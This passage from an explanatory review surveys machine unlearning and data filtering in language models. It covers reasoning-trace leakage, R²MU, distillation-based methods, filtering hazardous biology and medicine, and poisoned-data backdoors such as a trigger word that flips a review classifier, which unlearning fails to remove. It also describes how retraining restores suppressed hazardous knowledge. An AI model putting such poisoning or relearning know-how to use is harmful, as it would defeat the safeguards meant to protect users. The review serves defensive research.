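Training against the reasoning traces alone weakened the answers almost as much as training against the answers did, so the model evidently relied on its trace to reach the answer. But it could also produce answers without the trace. A model trained to reply "I don't know" in both the trace and the answer seemed to have forgotten everything by the fourth pass through the data, yet it gave much of the supposedly forgotten material when the researchers made it answer without thinking.

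Yoon and colleagues recommend the rewritten traces because they preserve coherent reasoning. Their utility score does not test this, since it covers facts about other authors and the world and includes no mathematics. The rewritten traces had the worst utility score of the four.

### Losses in mathematics

Wang and colleagues did test reasoning, using AIME 2024 (competition math problems), MATH-500 (500 math problems of varying difficulty) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options each). NPO reduced the Qwen model's score to zero on all three. Guessing would have earned about 25% on GPQA Diamond, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the zero there. The model must have largely stopped producing usable answers.

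On these tests, RMU severely damaged the Qwen's mathematical reasoning but had little measurable effect on the Llama's. The Qwen fell from 93.8% to 72.9% on MATH-500, a loss of about 105 problems, which is far too large to be chance. The Llama went from 86.0% to 86.4% on the same test. It lost a few points on the other two tests, but its seven-point drop on AIME 2024 amounts to only about two of the 30 problems.

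### How R²MU works

Their remedy, R²MU, extends RMU to the reasoning traces and adds protection for mathematics. It has four steps.

1. Cut each text in the forget set into segments of equal length.
2. Place the marker that opens a chain of thought before each segment, and let the model write a trace, rᵢ.
3. Train the model so that its hidden representations of these traces, at one chosen layer, move towards a random vector. This is what RMU does to the texts themselves.
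4. At the same time, feed the model worked solutions to mathematics problems and penalise any change in how it represents them.

In symbols, with M for the representations at that layer, M₀ for those of the original model, u for the random vector and c for its scale, the two new terms are

L_trace = average of ‖M(rᵢ) − c·u‖²

L_maths = average of ‖M(s) − M₀(s)‖², where s is the reasoning in a worked solution

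and the whole objective is

L = L_RMU + α L_trace + β L_maths

The solutions come from LIMO, a small collection of high-quality mathematical reasoning. The last term only keeps the model's representations of such text where they were. It teaches no new mathematics directly, because it does not train the model to predict the solutions. The researchers got the best balance with α and β both set to 1.

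| Model and method | Traces that leak | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 72.5% | 33.3% | 86.0% | 38.9% | 53.0% |
| RMU | 19.7% | 26.0% | 86.4% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| R²MU without maths term | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45.6% |
| R²MU | 1.0% | 33.3% | 84.2% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 14B, original | 86.5% | 53.3% | 93.8% | 50.0% | 73.4% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 33.3% | 72.9% | 40.5% | 68.2% |
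| R²MU without maths term | 0.8% | 6.7% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 68.2% |
| R²MU | 0.0% | 50.0% | 91.0% | 48.0% | 68.4% |

The Llama without the maths term solved no problems on any of the three reasoning tests, yet its average MMLU score was within half a point of the RMU model's. A developer who checked only MMLU would not have noticed that one model could do competition mathematics and the other could not.

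The trace term probably does so much harm because much of a trace about a virus is general reasoning, such as restating the question, comparing options and expressing doubt. Pushing the whole trace towards a random vector also disrupts reasoning the model needs for algebra. The maths term has to be strong to limit this damage. The Llama scored 40.0% on MATH-500 with β at 0.25 and 84.2% with β at 1.

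Two of the three reasoning tests cover mathematics, as does the protective data. The recovery on GPQA Diamond suggests that the protection extends to science questions. Wang and colleagues did not test programming, law or planning, for which R²MU supplies no worked examples.

### When the trace turns to nonsense

R²MU has a low leak rate because Wang and colleagues' scoring counts a repetitive or irrelevant reasoning trace as a success. In the examples they print, the model's traces on forgotten subjects are just strings of "wait", "no" and "I think".

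Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, call this reasoning collapse. They applied R²MU to the Llama trained on R-TOFU's invented authors and found that 95% to 100% of its replies to questions about the forgotten authors were incoherent. Often the model never ended its chain of thought, so it never reached an answer. A utility score covering other authors and world facts also fell, from 0.787 in the original model to between 0.549 and 0.585 in the R²MU models. Maccoby and Wang used the settings that had worked best in the original experiments, which had a different forget set, so new tuning might have reduced the damage.

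They also found that R-TOFU's own score for forgetting in traces gives high scores to collapsed output. The score rises as a trace becomes less like the original, so a full stop repeated a thousand times scores very high. A trace that sensibly restates the question and then declines to answer scores lower, because its opening sentence matches the original. They kept only the part of the score based on a language model's judgement.

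Their alternative, REDaCT, does not change the model's weights. A small classifier checks the trace sentence by sentence. At the first sentence that reveals a fact the model is supposed to forget, the software cuts the trace, inserts 16 vectors in place of ordinary words, and lets the model continue from there. The researchers train these vectors to lead the model to a refusal. On R-TOFU, the model refused every question about the authors it was supposed to forget, in coherent language, and its utility was between 0.771 and 0.786. Replies to those questions took 5.9% longer.

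REDaCT suppresses knowledge, as Maccoby and Wang acknowledge, and anyone with the weights can run the model without the classifier. Their main results include no mathematics test. Since the weights are unchanged, mathematics should suffer only when the classifier mistakes a harmless sentence for a leak, which it never did on the retain set. But REDaCT preserves little reasoning about the forgotten subject. In the printed example, the model restates the question and then says that it does not know.

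Models that take images as well as text show a similar pattern. In *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) added reasoning traces to an existing benchmark of personal profiles with photographs. Their leakage score averages how often a trace contains the forgotten detail word for word and how often it implies it, as "He lives in Tokyo" implies that someone lives in Japan. Their second measure, reasoning capability retention, is the share of traces on other questions that a judge model finds valid and supported by the evidence in at least two of three readings.

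When the task was to remove 5% of the profiles from Qwen-2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, its leakage score fell from 82.4% to 73.2% after gradient ascent, 74.3% after NPO and 66.2% after R²MU. Every method that changed the weights also lowered reasoning retention. R²MU lowered it severely and again left the model repeating "wait". R²MU did much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments with text, because it damaged reasoning without stopping the leaks.

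Li and colleagues' own method, R-MUSE, alters hidden representations while the model runs. It first finds a direction, v, that separates refusals from replies that recall the forgotten facts. Then it compares step-by-step solutions with bare answers to find the directions the model uses for reasoning. If P is the projection onto those directions and h is the current representation, R-MUSE builds its adjustment from

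(I − P) v vᵀ h

which is the push towards refusal with any part that overlaps with reasoning taken out. A gate skips the adjustment for questions that seem unrelated to the forget set. The leakage score fell to 48.2%, the lowest of any method but still high for a privacy tool.

When the researchers removed both the projection and the gate, accuracy on the profiles the model was supposed to keep fell from 54.0% to 34.0%, while accuracy on the forgotten profiles rose slightly, from 32.5% to 36.0%. Sparing the reasoning directions therefore did not weaken the forgetting. The gate alone would prevent a good deal of harm to unrelated questions, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the projection.

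### Missing facts or a blunt update?

Deleting facts could harm reasoning in two ways. The model may have needed those facts to reason, in which case some loss is unavoidable. Or the update may have also changed weights used for reasoning, in which case a more precise method could avoid the loss.

For mathematics, the evidence strongly suggests that the loss comes from a blunt update rather than from missing facts. Forgetting ten invented authors by gradient ascent reduced GSM8K accuracy to almost zero, although school maths problems don't require their biographies. Wang and colleagues used RMU to make a Qwen model forget biology, which algebra doesn't depend on either, and also ran it with a forget set of about 1,000 safety-related prompts with reasoning traces. The model scored 72.9% on MATH-500 after forgetting biology and 72.2% with the safety set, and 33.3% on AIME 2024 in both cases.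 If missing facts had caused the loss, it should have differed between the two sets.

Adding R²MU's maths term brought the Llama from zero back to 84.2% on MATH-500, while accuracy on the hazardous biology questions stayed at about 31%. This also suggests that a model can regain its mathematical ability without regaining the deleted biology. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models never learned most of the hazardous biology, and they show no comparable loss of general ability.

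However, R²MU recovered almost none of the loss in MMLU score, which was about seven points for the Llama and five for the Qwen. MMLU includes virology, medicine and several other biological subjects, so some of the lost points may come from questions that required the deleted knowledge. They may equally come from broader damage to subjects that the mathematical solutions did not protect. Missing knowledge should affect mainly biology, so scores for each subject would help to distinguish the two causes, but Wang and colleagues report only the total.

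Their results also don't cover forget sets that contain the facts a problem uses, such as the isolated sums that helped Lee and colleagues' model with multi-step arithmetic. If a model did worse after such a deletion, open-book questions would help show whether it lacked the facts or had become less able to reason with them, because supplying the facts would fix only the first problem.

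## Do skills and conclusions learned from deleted data disappear with it?

Worse mathematics is a sign of failure when a developer deletes biology from a model, but it might be the goal when the deleted data taught the model some of its mathematics. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who has to make a model unlearn mathematical reasoning traces that another company's model wrote. A model that refuses the original problems may still solve others with a skill it learned from the traces.

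Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of using it to extract capabilities, including chain-of-thought reasoning, from American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

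Researchers could test the reasoning-traces case directly by fine-tuning a model on a known set of traces, making it unlearn them, and comparing its score on new kinds of problems with its score before the fine-tuning. This would be fairly simple because the original model serves as the reference, so nothing has to be retrained. No published study appears to have done this.

Researchers who have a retrained reference model mostly use it to check facts and passages. In *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026), for instance, the SHIFT method came 3.7 times as close to the retrained model on TOFU as the next best method, but TOFU tests what a model remembers about invented authors. Work on reasoning models tries to preserve skills, which is the opposite of what this case requires. Wang and colleagues, who developed R²MU, count any loss of mathematical skill as damage.

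### Unlearning multiplication

In the closest experiment, Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) trained small models from scratch so that they would know exactly which data had taught which skill. In one setting, the forget set was multiplication and division, written as equations and as word problems, and the retain set was addition and subtraction. In the other, the forget set was a billion tokens of Korean and the retain set was a billion tokens of English. For each setting, they also trained a reference model without the forget set.

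They began with the best possible result of unlearning, judged by behaviour alone. They trained the original model, which could multiply, to give the same output probabilities as the reference model on both the forget set and the retain set. By the end, the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how far apart their probabilities are, was close to zero. Then they retrained both models on multiplication and division for up to 500 steps. The model that could once multiply regained the skill much faster than the reference model learned it. The same happened with Korean.

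As a control, they trained a new network with random starting weights to copy the same outputs. It relearned about as slowly as the reference model. Both copies behaved almost identically before the retraining, so the difference must have been in their weights. The original model still had most of what it needed to multiply but had stopped using it.

This is a problem for any audit that compares outputs, as Cho and colleagues' FADE does. A model can score close to zero on such a measure, and so appear to have unlearned the data almost perfectly, even though a short round of training would restore the skill.

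### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

Developers rarely have a reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues tried the same thing with models unlearned by ordinary methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, representation misdirection (RMU), and maximum entropy, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens when it sees text from the forget set. All three methods suppressed the skill, but retraining quickly restored it in each case.

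The researchers then trained a new network of the same design, with random starting weights, to imitate each unlearned model. The new networks relearned much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as the reference model. The improvement was smallest for RMU in arithmetic, probably because the unlearned model being imitated was poor. It solved only 62% of addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the maximum entropy model.

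This is because the new network learns only from the old one's outputs. It can't pick up a skill that never appears in them, even if the old network's weights still hold it.

This also limits what distillation could do in the reasoning-traces case. If the unlearned model refuses the disputed problems but still solves other mathematics better than the reference model would, a new network trained to imitate its outputs will presumably acquire that skill, just as the developer's model acquired it from the other company's model. Distillation can remove the skill only if unlearning has already hidden the skill itself and not just the original examples.

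Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. The damage consists of shrinking the weights and adding noise:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 produces a new network. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one until it has regained at least 95% of its performance on the retain set, or has been through the training data once. Raising α made the skill harder to relearn but increased the computation needed for the repair, while β had much less effect. At its strongest, UNDO made relearning as hard as training on perfectly filtered data did, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas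 filtering requires checking all of it.

The results were weaker on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. The knowledge came back more slowly than after ordinary unlearning, but the model's MMLU score was about 4.9% lower on average, and other methods struck a similar balance between the two. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training did.

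These experiments show that unlearning can suppress a skill along with the examples that taught it, and that the skill usually stays in the weights. They don't show what happens to less closely related skills, because the test problems, though new, were multiplication and division problems like those in the forget set. Practice in division may also have made the model better at fractions, or at turning a word problem into an equation, but Lee and colleagues did not measure that.

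### Behaviours learned from poisoned data

It is often hard to tell how much of a skill a model learned from the forget set, because other data teaches the same skill. Poisoned data mostly avoids this problem. Ordinary film reviews would not teach a model to change its classification of a review whenever the word "Disney" appears, so a model that does this learned it from the poisoned data.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this to test eight unlearning methods. They poisoned the training data of an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that judged film reviews, typically altering 1.5% of the examples. They then gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. This is a generous test, since a real developer would rarely know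 every poisoned example.

One attack made the review model give an answer the attacker had chosen in response to a trigger word. Another used slightly altered training pictures to make the image classifier mislabel particular pictures it had never seen. A third made the classifier worse at everything. No method matched retraining at both removing the poison's effects and keeping the model accurate.

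Some methods did well against some attacks. In one version of the third attack, 1,250 altered images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without them. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, while gradient ascent lowered it to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. But continued training typically failed to undo the attacks aimed at particular pictures, even when overall accuracy was close to that of the retrained model, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed that the poison remained. *MUBox* (2025), which also tested image classifiers, likewise found that success depended heavily on the type of attack and its setting.

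Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a kind of poison that has almost no effect on how well a model performs but leaves a detectable trace. They add random noise ξ to some training examples and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they compute for each example

I = (g · ξ) ÷ (ε × ‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original, noise-free input, ε is the standard deviation of the noise, and g · ξ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the model has never been trained on that noise, g and ξ are unrelated, and I varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An average clearly above zero means that the model's weights still reflect the noise. Most of the eight methods looked successful on a standard test of whether an example was in the training data, which checks whether the model's loss on that example is unusually low. None of them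 fully passed the noise test.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poison is hard to remove. Poisoned examples seem to move a model's weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a short unlearning run may not bring them back. They also seem to move the weights in directions almost at right angles to those in which clean examples move them, so further training on clean data would barely reverse the change. The researchers tested these ideas only on linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than a language model.

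The second reason probably doesn't apply to a skill such as algebra, because the permitted training data teaches algebra too. That could make the problem worse, since further training on permitted data might strengthen a mathematical skill that the model gained from disputed traces, whereas it would only leave a hidden trigger in place.

Retraining can also fail when the forget set is incomplete. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data and the developer had found 80% of the manipulated examples. Retraining without those examples did not remove the harm, because the remaining fifth was enough to teach the behaviour again. When a few examples can teach a behaviour, the success of retraining therefore depends on how many of them the developer finds. Selective synaptic dampening, a method that weakens the weights most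 important to the forget set, removed the effect of one common trigger attack even when the developer knew only 10% of the poisoned examples. However, this method was among the eight that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, so its success against one attack does not guarantee success against others.

### Knowledge that bad documents displaced

Training on a document can also remove knowledge from a model. If a model could correctly name the country where Nelson Mandela was born and was then trained on pages with the wrong country, a reference model trained without those pages would still give the correct answer. Unlearning the pages should therefore restore the correct answer as well as remove the false one.

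*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2025) tested this. The researchers collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, and Llama-3 8B correctly answered questions about 65.8% of them. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages, each containing five false facts about one of these people, and the researchers trained the model on these passages. Training on the false facts alone lowered accuracy only to 61.5%. When each passage also had 25 true facts about unrelated subjects, accuracy fell to 44.5%, perhaps because the passages were longer and more varied.

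Finally, they unlearned the passages by three methods: gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO), and a method that pushes the model's predictions on the passages as far as possible from their previous values, measured by KL divergence. None of the methods had access to the correct facts. The table shows what happened to answers that were right until the false passages changed them. In this version, each passage had 20 unrelated facts.

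| Method | Correct answer restored | New wrong answer | False answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| KL divergence | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% |

NPO and gradient ascent gave very different results when compared with the model that never saw the false passages. NPO brought overall accuracy back to between 62.8% and 64.9%, whatever the amount of unrelated text. Gradient ascent left accuracy lower than the false passages had, because it also damaged answers that the model still had right. A test that checked only whether the false answer had gone would have made the two methods look similar, with 94% for NPO and 88% for gradient ascent.

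NPO's success means that the correct facts had survived in the model while it was giving false answers. Merullo and colleagues saw something similar in their image classifier, which labelled many pictures correctly once they had removed the wrong labels it had memorised. However, Rezaei and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, both to teach the model the false facts and to make it unlearn them. This may have made recovery easier than usual. False documents in a model's original training might do more lasting damage.

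Recovery also depended on how well the model had known the subject. It usually regained a person's country of citizenship, which it had known well, but in most cases it did not regain causes of death or awards. Removing the unrelated facts from the forget set also raised accuracy after the KL method from 42% to 59% in one version, while NPO did about as well as before.

In a separate experiment, no method worked. Rezaei and colleagues took Wikipedia passages and replaced common names with those of five of the famous people, rather than listing false facts. A passage about someone called John might then describe his life as Nelson Mandela's. Accuracy on questions about the five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and the best method raised it only to 32.4%. The researchers do not know why. The result is worrying for anyone who hopes to undo the effects of large amounts of messy data, since real documents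 are more likely to contain many scattered errors than to repeat a neat list of them.

### Conclusions and the steps behind them

A model may also hold conclusions that depend on a deleted fact. Researchers first studied this problem in knowledge editing. For example, if an edit changes who a model says someone's mother is, the model's answer about that person's grandmother should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues called such consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024), and found that editing methods at the time often failed to produce them. An edited model could state the new fact and still give answers that followed from the old one.

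Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, used unlearning to test whether a model relies on the reasoning steps it writes down. Earlier researchers had inserted a mistake into the written steps, but a model can ignore the mistake and recall the right information from its weights. Tutek and colleagues therefore tried to remove the information from the weights.

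The experiments used four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions on subjects such as school science and sport. The procedure has four steps.

1. The model writes a chain of thought and answers the question.
2. The researchers split the chain into sentences.
3. Starting each time from the original model, they use NPO to make it unlearn one sentence.
4. They ask the question again, and the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

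At first, unlearning a sentence often destroyed the model's ability to express reasoning. The researchers solved this by applying the unlearning loss only to content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, and not to connecting words. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they pushed whole reasoning traces towards random values. Both cases suggest that it helps to separate a trace's subject matter from its general language of reasoning.

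For between 22% and 71% of the questions, depending on the model and the subject, unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer. The models' MMLU scores hardly changed, and between 95% and 99.5% of their answers to other questions from the same set stayed the same. Unlearning affected more than the choice of answer, since the reasoning the changed models wrote out afterward usually supported the new answer. GPT-4o mini classified the old and new reasoning as supporting different answers in 67% to 94% of the cases it examined.

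This is evidence that a model can lose a conclusion when a developer removes the information supporting it, but the percentages probably overstate how often this happens. Each chain had about five sentences, so the researchers had about five chances to change each answer. If unlearning a sentence changes 3% of unrelated answers by accident, five attempts would change about 14% of answers (1 − 0.97⁵) even if none of the sentences mattered. Some sentences also stated the answer outright. Unlearning one of these may directly make the model less likely to choose that answer, without affecting any chain of inference.

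The cases where the answer stayed the same are even harder to interpret. Unlearning reduced the probability of a sentence by only 19% to 72% on average, so the model may still have had the information. It may instead have reached the same answer by another route that removing one sentence at a time would not block, or the written reasoning may never have been the basis for the answer. Tutek and colleagues found that the answer changed more often where unlearning was stronger, with a correlation of 0.94, which suggests that incomplete unlearning explains many of these cases. But stronger unlearning also has more side effects, which change answers too.

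The experiment covers only questions that the model answered the same way with and without written reasoning, and it leaves out arithmetic, partly because the researchers consider facts easier to unlearn. It therefore provides little evidence about the mathematical skill in the reasoning-traces case.

It does suggest that a developer who wants to remove a conclusion will find it hard to choose which premises to delete, because the premises that look most important to a human reader are often not the ones whose removal changes the model's answer. People rated how well individual steps supported the model's answer, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the step. Leaving out the steps whose removal had made the original answer more likely raised the correlation to 0.27, which is still weak.

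## What can a model do if it never saw the facts?

Unlearning experiments start with a model that has already learned the material, so a poor score afterwards may mean only that the knowledge is suppressed rather than removed. Filtering the material out of the training data largely avoids this problem, because the model can learn about the subject only from text the filter missed. The filtered model also provides the reference that most unlearning studies lack. Comparing it with a model trained the same way on unfiltered data shows which facts and skills the removed text contributed.

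Such twins are rare because someone has to pay for training from scratch at least twice. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs under a computing contract worth $476,000, then released them so other researchers could test unlearning methods against them. Models trained only on historical text also lack certain facts, but filtering by subject allows a closer comparison because most of the training data stays the same.

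### A model without weapons-related biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons was harmless but related biology, such as the mutations that appear when a flu virus spreads through the air.

To build the filter, they had a language model list 6,178 specialist terms from 15,231 papers on the subject. The strong filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a final stage that used more scientific and instructional text. The list was deliberately broad. In one check it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The weaker filter used a second model to review the flagged documents in the final stage, and removed only 4.96% of that stage's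 documents. To keep the amount of training equal, they trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed subject, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Removed subject, fill-in | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
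| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (plausible next sentence) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The strongly filtered model scored at about chance on the fill-in questions. It still scored about ten points above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because some relevant text got past the filter, or because it could rule out some options using general knowledge of biology.

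Filtering mostly did not lower the general scores. The weaker filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA probably did not come from filtering, because brief training on exam questions raised that score by eight to ten points in both filtered and unfiltered models. Lost biology knowledge probably does not fully explain the strong filter's 1.7-point loss on MMLU. Only four of the 57 subjects are biology or close to it, so they would have had to lose about 24 points each on average to cause the whole drop, which is implausibly large for a model that averages 45%. The strong filter may also have removed useful text on other subjects, or the drop may be ordinary variation between training runs.

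These tests provide little evidence about long chains of reasoning. Three of them require everyday judgement or a sensible continuation, and the study included no test of multi-step mathematics such as GSM8K.

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models given safeguards only after ordinary training. But 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the original training text, so a determined attacker could retrain on more.

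Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text gave clearer evidence about what was in the weights. It quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like representation misdirection (RMU), disrupts a trained model's internal representations of unwanted text. Unrelated articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. The same retraining left the filtered models' scores on the removed subject unchanged, because they had little or nothing to recover.

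The researchers also tried to deepen the models' ignorance by training them on false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers to include errors, then mixed these versions into the final training stage. This often raised a filtered model's score on the removed subject. False papers should not teach true facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the model familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit patterns in the test questions. If so, a document can raise a test score without containing the facts that the test asks for.

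### The missing facts supplied in the prompt

When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a paper's abstract and a question about it, the filtered models and the unfiltered model both answered well. The filtered models lacked the knowledge but could still read a technical passage about viruses and apply it to a question.

They presumably learned to do this from the more than 90% of documents that the filter kept, which included other science and ordinary prose. That would fit Ruis and colleagues' finding that a model draws on many documents for a procedure but only a few for a fact.

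Models that had undergone circuit breaking, by contrast, did poorly on these questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering produced a model that lacked the facts and struggled to use them when a user supplied them. However, no combination held up when the model was retrained and then given the abstract with the questions. Retraining probably restored the model's ability to use the text, and the abstract then provided the missing fact.

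Filtering alone is therefore weak protection when a model can search the web, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model's help. They also suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology to use with a filtered model.

These questions mostly test reading, though. The study did not test whether filtering weakens a model's ability to combine ten papers into a working laboratory procedure, which would require much more than reading.

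### Filtering words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data and tried to keep biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not animal behaviour or non-medical genetics. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

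Document filtering drops a whole page if a classifier labels it medical, while token filtering drops only the medical words and phrases. Rathi and Radford tried two versions of token filtering. Masking leaves the medical words in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each of those words in the input with a placeholder.

A model can learn a skill from fragments that a document filter would miss. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an earlier language model that OpenAI trained on English documents. A few of these documents contained bits of French, such as the quotation "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" in the middle of an English sentence. GPT-2 learned enough from them to show basic French abilities when given a suitable prompt. A document filter that looks for French would probably keep an English page with one French phrase in it, while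 a token filter could remove the phrase and keep the rest of the page.

Medical text was scattered in the same way. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. The document filter flagged 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those were not medical, so it discarded a lot of harmless text. It also left medical fragments in roughly 60% of all documents.

To compare the two methods, Rathi and Radford measured each filtered model's loss on medical articles and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

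slowdown = computation used for the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The researchers increased training text in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, document filtering left the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicting medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and token removal left it predicting about as well as one with 22 million. Even the smallest model in the series was larger than that, so the 7,000 figure probably comes from extending the trend beyond the measured points. The exact number is uncertain, but the difference between the methods is large.

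Both slowdowns grew with model size, because extra computation improved medical predictions less in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filtering 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

Measuring loss on medical text favours masking, because masking does not train the model to predict those words. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on exam questions. The filtered models scored near chance on Indian medical entrance exams and on questions from the American medical licensing exam. Their scores in the humanities and in sciences other than biology did not noticeably change. Token filtering lowered the biology score slightly.

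Answers to common health questions show how an otherwise fluent model writes when it lacks medical knowledge. When asked how adults get botulism, the masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it compared temperatures in degrees, apparently interpreting "cold" as cold weather. The model trained with token removal listed regular lung cleaning and keeping the lungs out of the sun as ways to prevent lung cancer. These answers are laid out like medical advice, and some follow sensibly from a wrong starting point. Others repeat the same few words. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer than in the unfiltered model, but barely reduced performance on ordinary instructions.

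These models might also be worse at using medical text in a prompt than O'Brien and colleagues' models were at using biology text. The models trained with removal had never seen most medical vocabulary, and Rathi and Radford found that filtered models almost always misused medical words that a question introduced. They did not test the models on questions that came with the relevant text. A thorough enough filter might remove the vocabulary a model needs to learn from a supplied page, but larger models might work out the meaning of unfamiliar words from the page itself.

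The filtered models could still recognise medicine. A probe told medical from non-medical words almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models got larger. But it did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a probe's success is poor evidence that a model knows a subject. Recognising the subject is also useful. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with token removal refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions.

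Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects medical knowledge, while a developer wants to remove whatever builds medical capability. The two overlap, but some training text may improve a model's diagnoses without mentioning medicine. A page on conditional probability, for instance, might help a model interpret a test result. No medical filter would remove that page, and most developers would want to keep it.

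Some behaviours may depend even less on particular documents. Filtering toxic text has not reliably made models harder to push into toxic behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require it. If so, developers can learn little from their success with biology about removing a habit or a broad skill.

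### Confining a subject to a few weights

Filters miss some of the text they are meant to remove, and the model then trains on it as usual. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces selective gradient masking, a method that tolerates such mistakes. It keeps the unwanted text in the training data but reserves a small part of the network for it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

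| Training text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole model reads it, but only the reserved weights change |
| Confidently labelled as acceptable | The model reads it with the reserved weights switched off, and the other weights change |
| Unlabelled | The whole model reads it, and all weights can change |

The training in the second row prepares the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. Otherwise, deleting those weights might damage abilities that had come to depend on them.

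In the first experiment, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer for Spanish, and left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model train normally on all 144 million tokens.

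This seems to happen because the reserved weights become good at Spanish early on. When unlabelled Spanish appears, the model already uses those weights to process it, so most of the learning happens there. The share of information that leaked into the other weights fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are very small.

In the second experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their masking method with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of performance on other subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Masking also made the model learn general material a little more slowly, which was equivalent to losing about 5% of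 the training computation.

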